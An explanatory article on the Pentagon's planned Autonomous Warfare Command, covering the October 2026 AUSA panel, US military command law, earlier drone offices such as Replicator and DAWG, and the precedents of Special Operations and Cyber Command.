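# The October 14, 2026 AUSA Panel on the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

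## How the US military divides authority between services and commands

On October 14, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments spoke at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) in Washington. They discussed the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned four-star headquarters for the military's autonomous and robotic systems. The panel is known for two statements, both reported that day in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The first was that the command amounts to a "generational change". The second, from Hegseth, was that each service will set up its own component command.

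AUSA is a private professional association for the Army's soldiers, veterans and supporters. Its 2026 meeting ran from October 12 to 14, and the panel was on the last morning. Defense News' *Pete Hegseth to discuss autonomous warfare at AUSA Annual 2026* (2026) gave the session's title as "Project Agincourt: Autonomous Warfare". Project Agincourt is the interim team preparing for the command. Its leader, Owen West, moderated the panel. The other panelists were Troy Meink, Secretary of the Air Force; Adam Telle, acting Secretary of the Army; Hung Cao, acting Secretary of the Navy; and Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary for special operations and low-intensity conflict.

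Many accounts of the event call Hegseth the Secretary of War. The official transcript, whose opening lines Targeted News Service carried, also uses that title and lists the U.S. Department of War as the issuer. Executive Order 14347 of September 5, 2025 introduced this second name for the Department of Defense, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the department describes it as a "secondary" designation. The statutes that define Hegseth's powers use "Secretary of Defense". Defense News used both titles on the same page, with "Secretary of War" in the article and "Secretary of Defense" in a photo caption.

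### Who raises forces and who uses them

The military departments recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. The combatant commands, joint headquarters with forces from several services, conduct operations with the resulting units. The Army still pays and equips a battalion it sends to the Middle East, but U.S. Central Command, whose commander may well be a Navy admiral, gives the battalion its missions.

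This arrangement took about forty years to settle. The Second World War convinced President Truman, among others, that the services needed closer coordination, while other people feared that a fully merged military would become too strong for civilians to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command describes the compromise that followed. The service chiefs, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had no power of command, but they kept executive and administrative responsibilities for the joint commands, through which they could influence operations. Some ambiguity about who was in charge lasted into the 1980s. After the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983, some observers blamed this ambiguity, and Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986.

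The act's central provision, section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the secretaries of the military departments to assign forces to the combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs. Those forces come under the combatant commander unless the Secretary of Defense decides otherwise. The chain of command for operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander, bypassing the service secretaries and service chiefs. The President may have orders pass through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but the Chairman only transmits them.

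Forces not assigned to a combatant command stay with their department, under a second chain of command that runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the service secretary. Because the two chains split below the Secretary of Defense, only Hegseth and the President can give orders down both or settle a dispute between a service and a combatant command over who controls a unit.

Until December 2016, the law required the military departments to assign "all forces" to combatant commands, except those needed for the departments' own functions and for multinational peacekeeping. Congress then changed the wording to "specified forces", so a new combatant command has no automatic claim on, for example, every Army drone unit. It gets the units that the Secretary of Defense specifies, within the force structure that the President prescribes for it.

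### What a service secretary can and cannot order

The U.S. Code makes the Secretary of the Army responsible for "all affairs" of the department and lists twelve functions, including recruiting, organizing, training, supplying, and equipping, which covers research and development. The secretary can prescribe the duties of soldiers and civilian staff and issue regulations. Parallel sections apply to the Navy and the Air Force. These powers would let Telle found a drone school, reorganize the Army's unassigned battalions around unmanned vehicles, or move money toward buying them, to the extent Congress has provided it.

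All these powers are subject to the authority of the Secretary of Defense and to the chapter of the code on combatant commands. Telle could not send a drone unit that belongs to Central Command on a mission or take it back, since a transfer out of a combatant command needs the Secretary's authority. The service secretaries must also run their departments to meet the operational needs of the combatant commands. Congress strengthened this duty in 2003 by removing the qualifier "to the maximum extent practicable" from the law.

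The three secretaries who shared the stage can speak for five services because two departments contain two services each. The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, and the Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force. (The Coast Guard is in the Department of Homeland Security.) Each of the five services has its own uniformed chief, who reports to the department's secretary. Taken literally, Hegseth's remark that each service will have a component command implies five new headquarters.

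Responsibilities for raising forces and using them partly overlap. A service secretary remains responsible for administering and supporting units after they are assigned to a combatant command. The combatant commander has authority over joint training and logistics as well as operations, and approves those parts of administration, equipment and internal organization that the mission requires. The U.S. Code also allows the Secretary of Defense, after consulting the service secretaries, to transfer some or all of the responsibility for administering and supporting assigned forces to another body, expressly including a combatant command.

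Administration and support plainly cover pay, housing and maintenance, but it is hard to say how much further they extend. Developing and buying a new class of weapon looks more like the equipping function that the law gives to the departments, and Congress has usually been involved when a joint command has received powers of that sort. The Congressional Research Service cites Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, which Congress established with "unique legal authorities". The question matters for the Autonomous Warfare Command because Hegseth wants it to have service-like authorities, meaning powers that the services usually hold, such as buying equipment.

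Funding is divided in the same way. The law provides for a separate budget proposal for the combatant commands, but the activities it names are joint exercises, force training, contingencies and selected operations, not weapons purchases. Most spending on a combatant command's work goes through the military departments to their component commands, and the Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to track it directly. A combatant commander without special budget powers can ask for a particular drone, but a service usually has to pay for it.

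### Combatant, sub-unified and component commands

A combatant command, such as Central Command, is a joint command with a broad, continuing mission, led by a four-star officer whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. There were eleven in mid-2026, and Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counted the planned command as the twelfth. Seven of the eleven are responsible for regions and four for functions: strategic deterrence, special operations, transport and cyberspace. Functional commands work across regional boundaries and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Command Plan and Combatant Commands*, provide unique capabilities to the regional commands and the services. Because regional commanders often use what functional commands supply, a functional command for autonomous systems would have to share its work with the regional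 ones.

The President can create a combatant command without a new law. In December 2018, President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in a short memorandum that cited the existing statute. He transferred Strategic Command's space responsibilities to the new command and directed the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress. The memorandum designated Space Command a functional command, but the Congressional Research Service now counts it among the regional commands, with a region that starts 100 kilometers above sea level and extends outward. The classified Unified Command Plan sets out each command's missions and forces.

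A sub-unified command is also joint, but it is part of a combatant command and answers to that command's four-star officer instead of the Secretary of Defense. U.S. Forces Korea, which dates from 1957, is a sub-unified command of Indo-Pacific Command. A sub-unified command can later become a combatant command, as Africa Command did in October 2008 after spending its first year under European Command.

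The head of a sub-unified command reports to a combatant commander rather than directly to the secretary of defense. In late April 2026, the secretary was still promising a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, as DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reported from a House hearing. Five months later, he announced a full combatant command.

A component command is the headquarters through which a single service supplies and manages its forces within a joint command. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, for example, is the Navy's component in Central Command. Its commander takes operational orders from the head of Central Command and deals with the Navy about people, ships and money. Sub-unified commands also have components. The encyclopedia entry *United States Forces Korea* lists the Eighth Army and the Seventh Air Force among that command's main elements, alongside naval, Marine and special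 operations headquarters.

Service component commands vary widely in size. When the Space Force set up its component in Korea in December 2022, U.S. Forces Korea announced that a lieutenant colonel, a rank that normally leads a battalion, had taken command. The Army's new Western Hemisphere Command at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, has a four-star commander. It is to serve as the Army component for both Northern Command and Southern Command, and will also include forces in the United States that remain under the Secretary of the Army. A service that promises a component command for autonomous warfare could therefore mean a small liaison staff or a headquarters with thousands of troops. The nearest precedent for the larger kind is Special Operations Command, whose service components train and equip much of its force.

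### Drone, unmanned and autonomous

Officials and reporters use "drone", "unmanned" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably. The headline of Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the new body as one for "military drone ops". At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the chairman, Roger Wicker, opened with the "small drone industrial base", introduced the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and then turned to the lessons of small unmanned systems in Ukraine, all within about a minute.

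"Unmanned" means that nobody is on board, and "drone" is the everyday word for an unmanned vehicle, most often one that flies. Both terms apply whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. In a remotely piloted system, a person makes them. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, the Air Force's large armed drone, sits at a ground station, flies the aircraft over a satellite link and decides when to fire. If the link fails, the aircraft can follow a programmed route, but it does not search for targets.

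In a partly autonomous system, software takes over some of the steps. With some of the small attack drones in Ukraine, the pilot chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link. Other systems find and classify possible targets by themselves and wait for someone to approve the shot.

A fully autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current interest in drones. The Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself when the crew leaves it in automatic mode. It is mounted on crewed ships and is not a drone, whereas the Reaper is a drone whose crew chooses the targets.

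The degree of autonomy is also better specified for each task than for a whole machine. A robotic boat may navigate alone for weeks and carry no weapon, or carry one that only a distant operator can fire. Calling the boat autonomous would correctly describe its steering but might mislead readers about its weapon. A software update can also change the degree of autonomy without visibly changing the boat.

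## Pentagon drone offices and proposals before September 2026

The line of offices that led to the Autonomous Warfare Command starts with the Replicator initiative, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced on August 28, 2023. The goal was to field several thousand unmanned systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can afford to lose them.

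### Replicator

Hicks wanted to offset the Chinese military's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Many cheap systems would spread American combat power over more targets, and an enemy might use an interceptor that cost far more than the drone it shot down.

Hicks was also trying to keep promising projects from stalling inside the Pentagon. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history of the initiative, describes several handover points where this happens, called "valleys of death", and identifies the gap between a working prototype and large-scale production as the hardest to close. Hicks chose to work within existing law and budgets, partly because experts on Congress had warned her that lawmakers would not take up further reforms until the department had made full use of the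 powers it had.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies, ran the project. Its director had reported directly to the Secretary of Defense since April 2023. To fund the project, the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million from other 2023 accounts, received $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. The systems it selected included the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that circles until its operator picks a target, and several reconnaissance and attack drones. Seven companies were to supply software for controlling the drones and making them work together.

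Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. The exact number is secret. T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator until a few months earlier, nevertheless said "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025). Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. But drones on order do not meet the goal Hicks set, because she had promised fielded systems.

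Besides money and paperwork, the obstacles included software failures, unreliable hardware, manufacturing delays and trouble getting drones from different companies to operate together, according to WJBC, a radio station summarizing reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Hicks and Sherman argue that the core of Replicator outlived the change of administration, and its later funding supports them. But they are judging their own program, and its survival is a separate matter from the missed deadline.

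### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In 2025 the Pentagon split Replicator. Its second part, which then-Secretary Lloyd Austin had added in September 2024 to counter small drones, went to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The rest moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new team within U.S. Special Operations Command. In November, The Washington Times (2025) published the Pentagon's confirmation of the move. DAWG's first director was Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, the vice commander of Special Operations Command.

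Sources disagree about what DAWG stands for. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) uses "Defense Autonomous Working Group", and The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* uses "Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group". The correct name is probably "Defense Autonomous Warfare Group", which the group's director, Marks, used in *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), written testimony for a Senate hearing on March 5. Hegseth used the same name in a June memo.

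Major General Steven Marks, who had taken over as director by then, defined the group's job as matching what commanders need with what engineers can develop and factories can build. Operators and engineers tested equipment together and worked out how to use it, and the services would then train the larger force. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), DAWG led on small unmanned boats and larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on the target, while Task Force 401 handled defenses against drones.

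A third effort, Drone Dominance, bought the smallest attack drones. Owen West, who later moderated the AUSA panel, was its senior adviser, and Travis Metz managed the program. It had $1.1 billion and was about to order 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. Senator Ted Budd said he seemed to read about a new drone program or office every week or so, and asked how the Pentagon would avoid duplication. West answered that senior officers were in contact and that the pilots all knew one another.

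DAWG's results are hard to judge from outside. Marks testified that the group had shortened development times and that "this model works", but he gave no quantities and deferred questions about long-range drones and undersea systems to classified sessions. Two former officials told The Washington Times that the new structure risked running into problems the Replicator team had already worked through. One wanted DAWG to remember that traditional contractors often cannot expand production quickly, while venture-backed firms can.

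Marks also looked beyond his own group, citing open-source reports on Rubicon, a Russian drone unit with its own funding, centralized purchasing, tactics and training. He told the senators that the advantage comes from organizing to use the technology as well as from owning it. The example is close to a case for a separate command, though it rests on secondhand reports about one foreign unit.

In April, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, far too much for a small test team and about 240 times the $225.9 million it had received for 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other 98 percent depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The midterm elections in November made future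 bills of that kind doubtful. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, defended the use of reconciliation by saying that the money stays available for longer and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

DAWG's own staff were probably never meant to spend most of the sum. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported that Hurst expected the services to carry out many of the programs. Yet the budget documents listed the whole amount as research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said that research money can buy equipment, but typically not a large lot of any one thing. That limit suits a team trying out new models every few weeks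 better than it suits mass production, which the same Pentagon official gave as the reason for creating DAWG.

### The sub-unified command promised in April

On April 29, 2026, eight days after the budget briefing, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce" a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. He called drones central to future wars and wanted the military to be better than its adversaries at expensive drones, cheap swarms and defenses against both. DefenseScoop noted that the sub-unified label usually marks a mission as lasting and important. DAWG did not have that status, and its predecessor had disappeared after two years.

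Hegseth did not specify which combatant command the new body would belong to. Special Operations Command was the natural candidate because it already housed DAWG. A day earlier, its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, had testified that it was the department's lead for experimentation in autonomy (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). But U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, had just announced an autonomous warfare command for use against drug cartels and in natural disasters, among other things. When DefenseScoop asked whether Hegseth meant Southern Command's new organization, a Pentagon official referred the reporters back to Hegseth's testimony.

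It is also unclear whether the sub-unified command ever existed. One line on the Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Warfare* web page refers to Hegseth's "recent creation" of it, but that is weak evidence that it had a commander, a staff or assigned forces.

### The Senate committee's four-star command

On June 11, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee released a summary of its annual defense policy bill, which it had approved 18 to 9. The bill provided for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer. Hegseth had promised a smaller step, a sub-unified command.

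Staff members who briefed reporters traced the idea to Replicator's shortcomings. One said, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), that the Pentagon had been buying drones without a coherent way to "force generate" them, which means turning equipment into units with the trained crews and spare parts a combatant commander needs to use them.

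One staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that committee members saw a need for "some measure of centralization" now because warfare was changing so fast. The staffer said the command would hand the job of raising unmanned forces to the services "sometime in the future", and that the Pentagon had long debated such a sequence internally.

The draft gave the command special authority over testing and evaluation, and "limited acquisition authorities" to buy drones from the marketplaces where the Pentagon offers them to units. Nothing in the staff's description suggests that the command could have run the development of a major new weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* listed the command's other duties, including force generation, joint training, doctrine and "operational employment through other combatant commands".

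Accounts differ on whether the bill would have required the Pentagon to create the command. The Arms Control Association called the provision a mandate. The committee's summary described the bill as "permitting the establishment" of the command, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* interpreted this as leaving the decision to the Pentagon. The committee's wording is the better guide to its intent.

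The Air & Space Forces Association, a private group that supports the Air Force and Space Force, asked the committee to drop the idea. In its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), dated July 6, the group's leaders argued that the people who design crewed aircraft should also develop the drones that will fly beside them, and likewise for submarines and armored vehicles. They also quoted David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who feared that a command built around one technology would add a layer between the drones and the commanders responsible for winning the battle when those commanders assign missions and choose targets.

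The letter's objection about combat is more convincing than its objection about development, because the draft would have had the new command work through the regional commands but did not specify who would decide when they disagreed. For development, the services already had the arrangement that the association preferred, and the association's leaders did not explain why that arrangement had produced so few drones.

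### The portfolio manager for unmanned systems

On July 1 the Pentagon released the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a seven-page memo that Hegseth had signed two days earlier. In it he complained that the United States had been slow to field drones at scale while its adversaries together made millions a year. He put one official, the direct reporting portfolio manager, in charge of developing, buying, fielding and sustaining unmanned systems across the Pentagon. The manager would report to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, and only Feinberg and Hegseth would have more authority over purchases in the portfolio.

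The Pentagon already had three such managers, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). The first, appointed in July 2025, ran the Golden Dome missile defense program. The others oversaw submarines and a group of major Air Force programs. The model is meant to remove layers of bureaucracy between a program and the department's leaders.

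The new manager's portfolio covered small and medium-sized drones, ground vehicles, most unmanned boats, counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarming. The manager had to coordinate with the submarine manager on underwater vehicles. Hegseth excluded the Navy's medium unmanned ship and existing major acquisition programs, so the Air Force kept its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the large drones meant to fly with fighter jets.

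Within the portfolio, the manager could decide when a program moved to its next stage, judge when a system was ready for mass production and, where the law allowed, stop its fielding. The manager could also direct changes to the services' drone budgets, with Feinberg settling disputes. The service secretaries had to make purchases as the manager directed, as far as the law permitted. They kept their formal responsibility for equipping their forces and got seats on an executive board chaired by Feinberg, but lost much of their say over which drones to buy.

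The portfolio manager also took charge of DAWG and Task Force 401, although their staff stayed where they were. DAWG therefore had two superiors, Special Operations Command for its staff and the portfolio manager for its missions and funding lines. In the memo, Hegseth set no separate budget for the new office, whose leverage came from its control over other offices' money.

The office had no results at first because it had no director. A Pentagon spokesperson would not tell reporters whether anyone was filling the post, even temporarily, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. Hegseth had ordered an inventory of all drone programs within 90 days of the director's appointment and, within 120 days, a plan for carrying out the main changes.

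### Why the plan grew into a full command

Hegseth did not mention a new command in the memo, let alone explain why a sub-unified command might be too little. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* called the memo's timing, 18 days after the committee published its summary, "hard to read as coincidence". The Pentagon certainly knew of the Senate proposal by then, but the order of events cannot show that the proposal changed Hegseth's mind.

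The portfolio manager could buy drones, but under Hegseth's memo it had no authority over the "operational employment of military forces". DAWG could test equipment and develop tactics but relied on the services to train most of the troops. A sub-unified command could have conducted operations, but only under a four-star commander with other priorities. These limits gave anyone who wanted training, doctrine and operations under one senior officer good reason to prefer a full combatant command, which the Senate draft offered. Hegseth may have reasoned this way, but the documents from before September do not establish it.

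In December 2025, the Pentagon floated plans to cut the number of combatant commands from eleven to eight, according to Responsible Statecraft. These plans make it less likely that the Pentagon was already working toward a new one.

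## The command as announced at Quantico on September 30, 2026

Five months after promising a sub-unified command, Hegseth announced a full combatant command in a "State of the Force" address to staff sergeants, captains and their equivalents in the other services at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a condensed version of the Pentagon's press release, lists the command with five other initiatives, including officer-training programs at five universities and an Office of Religious Affairs. The command adds a four-star post, but the speech also covered cuts to the senior ranks, according to Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026).

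### Powers, job specialties and the target date

Hegseth argued from the war in Ukraine. Vincent quoted him as saying its lesson was that a military needs a system designed for adapting, "not that one type of drone wins wars". *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reproduced a passage in which he called expensive precision weapons "bolts of lightning" and said the military also needs "steady wind and rain", meaning masses of cheap drones that keep up the pressure and cost an enemy more to stop than they cost to send. Hicks had given nearly the same reason for Replicator three years earlier.

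The new body is to be a functional combatant command under a four-star officer, with what Hegseth called "service-like authorities". He listed manpower, budget and acquisition authorities, along with career paths for officers and enlisted personnel. A commander with all of these could decide which drones to develop, fund them, buy them through the command's own contracting officers and count on having trained people to operate them.

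Hegseth described one change as already under way, saying the Pentagon was "today" phasing in new military occupational specialties within each military department. A specialty is the job code that determines which school a soldier attends, which posts the soldier can fill and, to a large extent, whom the soldier competes with for promotion. The Navy and the Air Force have other names for their codes. An infantryman who becomes skilled at flying attack drones but keeps an infantry code may be sent to an ordinary rifle squad at the next transfer, and the drone unit must then train a replacement. The departments can create such codes under their existing powers, without waiting for the command or Congress.

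The rest of the announcement was a plan. Hegseth set October 1, 2027 as the target date, said the department would work with Congress on the necessary legislation, and promised that a four-star commander would "soon" begin preparations. The headline on Vincent's report described the United States as creating the command that day. Vincent (2026) used the more accurate word "proposed" two months later, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon's release called the change the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history, a claim nobody can check until the command exists.

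The written order that accompanied the speech was narrower than the speech. It is a memo on Project Agincourt as a "pathway" to the command, and Turse cites it as the source for the 2027 date. In the memo and the release, Hegseth assigned people to prepare the command but did not assign forces to it.

### Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt shares its name with the battle of 1415 in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a French army full of armored knights. Hegseth gave the project to the office of the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which he had created in June without naming a director. He now named Owen West and Max Strasiser to run it, in what the release calls a "CEO-COO partnership".

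West was already the director of the Defense Innovation Unit and had been the assistant secretary for special operations in Trump's first term. Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief and the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school. Hegseth put West in charge of "strategic risk, resources, and scale" and Strasiser in charge of solving operational problems and "the realities of employment in combat". Roughly, Strasiser is to find out whether a system helps troops in combat, and West is to find the money and factories to produce it. The June memo provided for one director, so formal decisions presumably fall to West.

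The office gave the two considerable power over purchases. Under the June memo from the Department of War, the portfolio manager can set and enforce joint technical standards, write safety certification rules, choose which contracting offices handle a purchase, and hire staff despite hiring freezes. The memo also gave the director 60 days from appointment to send Deputy Secretary Feinberg an organizational plan and a list of any further authorities the office needs, and 90 days to send him a plan that covers coordination with the combatant commands. Counted from the day of the speech, those deadlines fell on November 29 and December 29, 2026.

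The team is to try out a method that Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", as opposed to acquisition "that happens at the Pentagon". In the conventional process, a unit reports a problem to its service. The service writes a requirement, requests money in a budget that it starts preparing about two years ahead, runs a competition, tests the winning product and distributes it. The unit has little say after reporting the problem, and the enemy may have changed tactics by the time the equipment arrives.

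Hegseth and his team have not published a step-by-step procedure, but the speech and the June memo together suggest one. Suppose that a battalion keeps losing drones to a new kind of jamming:

1. The battalion describes the problem instead of specifying a product.
2. Its drone operators work directly with engineers and companies, and someone close to the unit has the money and the authority to pay for a trial.
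3. The unit tries out the fix, in combat where that is feasible, and the engineers revise it, perhaps several times.
4. If the fix works, the portfolio manager's office decides whether it is ready for mass production and directs a service's contracting office to buy it.
5. The services distribute it to other units, train crews and keep it supplied with parts and software.

West and Strasiser addressed an open letter to the military and industry in October. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they intend to measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a scalable, fielded solution rather than by paperwork milestones. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

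The first three steps resemble what Ukrainian units and their suppliers do, and small American teams have done similar things. Replicator ran into trouble at the fourth, and moving money closer to the front does little to fix that. Factories need large, predictable orders, which come from appropriations rather than a battalion's trial budget. Congress also restricts what equipment units can buy with their operating funds. And if ten battalions solve the jamming problem in ten ways, the services end up with ten sets of batteries, spare parts and control stations. The decision to make nine battalions give up a drone they like then has to be made "at the Pentagon."

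### What the President can establish and what needs Congress

Under section 161 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, Trump could create the Autonomous Warfare Command by memorandum, as he did Space Command. He would have to act through the Secretary of Defense, with the advice of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He would also have to notify Congress within 60 days, unless hostilities were under way or imminent. Hegseth could then have the military departments assign drone units to the command.

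The Senate would still have to confirm the four-star commander, and Congress limits the number of officers at that rank. The larger difficulty is that a command created this way would have no budget of its own for developing and buying drones.

Hegseth can fill part of this gap by order, and could try to give a combatant commander powers like those he gave the portfolio manager by memo. But a later secretary could withdraw such an order, and the money would remain in accounts that Congress has appropriated for other offices. The Pentagon can move only limited amounts between those accounts. The command needs a statute to get a permanent budget and the right to buy equipment in its own name, which is presumably the legislation Hegseth had in mind.

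The command's target date, October 1, 2027, is the first day of fiscal year 2028, which leaves little time for legislation. Congress usually makes changes of this kind in the annual defense policy bill, which it passed in December in each of the five years before 2026. On that pattern, the bill for fiscal 2028 would pass about two months after the target date. The bill for fiscal 2027 was already before Congress when Hegseth spoke, and the Senate committee's version included a four-star command for robotic systems. But Novelly (2026) noted in June, in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, that the command depended on the committee's version becoming law.

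The command's legal authority and its start-up funds also come in separate bills. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the funds are to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass. Congress could therefore approve the command without giving it the money to do much.

### The precedents of Special Operations Command and Cyber Command

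The closest model for service-like authorities is U.S. Special Operations Command. Before 1986, each service had its own special operations units and tended to neglect them when money was short, because it cared more about its ships, fighter jets or armored divisions. After the failed rescue in Iran, Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen pushed through a law that the Pentagon opposed. Congress attached it to the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987, which President Reagan signed in November 1986.

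The law directed the President to establish a special operations command under a four-star officer. It also created the assistant secretary post that Derrick Anderson, an AUSA panelist, now holds. The law required the Pentagon to give special operations a separate category in its long-term budget plan. This category, Major Force Program 11, keeps the money apart from the services' own budgets, so a service cannot simply divert it to other needs, such as submarines.

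Special Operations Command gets its powers from section 167 of Title 10. Its commander prepares budget proposals, controls spending, sets training and doctrine, and can develop and buy "special operations-peculiar" equipment through the command's own acquisition executive. The services still provide standard equipment. For a special operations transport plane, for example, the Air Force buys the basic C-130 and the command pays for additions such as a radar for flying low at night.

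The command opened in April 1987, but disputes inside the Pentagon over who controlled its money lasted until Deputy Secretary William Taft settled them in the command's favor in January 1989. The command took full charge of its budget program only in October 1991, nearly five years after the law backing it was enacted. In *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command*, Arnold Punaro (2026), a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, writes that the technology has changed "but the underlying question is much the same", namely what the Pentagon should do when a capability becomes central to how the country fights.

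Cyber Command gained its powers gradually. Defense Secretary Robert Gates established it by memo in June 2009 as a sub-unified command of Strategic Command. Congress gave it limited buying authority in 2015, capped at $75 million a year, and in December 2016 required the President to make it a full combatant command. It became one in May 2018, and its commander gained direct control over the budget for the main cyber forces in 2024.

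In April 2026, Hegseth was still promising a sub-unified command and seemed to be following the Cyber Command route, which is slow but lets Congress watch a small organization at work before giving it more power. The plan he announced at Quantico combines the rank and powers of Special Operations Command with a one-year schedule, and neither precedent came close to that. Judging by the two histories, a partial success on October 1, 2027 might be a command with a commander, a flag and a staff, but a budget still under negotiation.

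### The arguments for and against a single command

Hegseth's main argument is speed. He wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that people who see a drone fail can get it changed without going through a service's headquarters. One former defense official told Turse that inertia and institutional roadblocks would get in the way. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Reshaping Defense* (2026) that some of Hegseth's initiatives had bipartisan support and others faced opposition, but that all had a long process ahead.

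Both objections are about how hard the command will be to set up, and it might still be fast once it works. A more awkward point for Hegseth is that the portfolio manager already has many of the purchasing powers on which speed depends. A command would add authority over forces, training and doctrine. That could shorten the time between delivering a drone and having a unit that knows how to fight with it, the gap Senate staff members complained about in June, but it would do little for contracting.

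Common standards are a weaker reason for the command because in June, three months before announcing it, Hegseth gave the portfolio manager the power to enforce them. Replicator's drones had trouble working together, and a single buyer could require shared radios and software interfaces. The main remaining argument for a command concerns the programs Hegseth excluded from the portfolio, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The portfolio manager can only coordinate with the owners of those programs, and a four-star officer might have more influence over them.

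The case for a separate career path predates Hegseth's plan. In September 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps. According to *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025), the think tank reasoned that sensors, AI and autonomy would determine whether the United States could offset the larger forces of China and other adversaries. At Quantico, Hegseth similarly called for "institutional knowledge and career paths" for people who specialize in autonomous warfare.

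Special Operations Command can monitor its officers' promotions and assignments, but the services decide them. Cyber Command has struggled for years because the services recruit, train and retain cyber specialists in different ways. A new combatant command would have the same problem unless Congress gave it unusual powers over personnel. The new job specialties, which belong to the military departments, could do more for careers than the command itself.

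Hegseth has since answered Senator Ted Budd's question about duplication better than West did in March, by putting West and Strasiser in charge of the office that directs both DAWG and the counter-drone task force. This arrangement addresses the duplication only until October 2027, after which a portfolio manager who reports to Feinberg and a four-star commander who reports to Hegseth could both have authority over drone purchases. Moving the office into the command would solve this, but it would also make a civilian-led purchasing office part of a military headquarters.

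Special Operations Command is a partial answer to retired general David Deptula's objection that a separate command would come between drones and the commanders who need them. By law, its main job is to prepare forces, and regional commanders run special operations missions in their regions unless the President or the Secretary of Defense decides otherwise. An autonomous warfare command could work the same way, sending trained drone units to Central Command or Indo-Pacific Command without running their battles.

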